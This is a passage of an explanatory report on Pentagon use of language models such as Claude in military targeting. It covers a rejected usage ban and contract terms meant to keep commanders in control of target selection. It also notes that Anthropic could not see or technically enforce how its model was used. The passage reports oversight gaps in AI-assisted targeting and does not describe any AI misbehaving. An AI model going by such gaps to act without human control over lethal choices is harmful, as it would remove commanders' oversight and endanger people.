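The Pentagon's rejection of the ban also does not show that it uses language models in autonomous weapons. As of April, the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon used Claude or any comparable model in this way. Maven's asset recommender is probably a separate component, so a restriction on the language model might not affect it.

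To prevent delegated targeting, a supplier would need different contract terms. These could require the software to show discarded options, record who set the weights and block an attack until someone had resolved every warning. Such terms would limit how the software presents a choice and leave the choice to the military. But they would be hard to enforce. Anthropic, for example, could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy.

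Suppliers may be reluctant to ask for requirements that keep the commander in control. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the appeals court's reading against other US companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The Pentagon could avoid that conflict by writing the same requirements into its own specifications, so that no company would have a veto.
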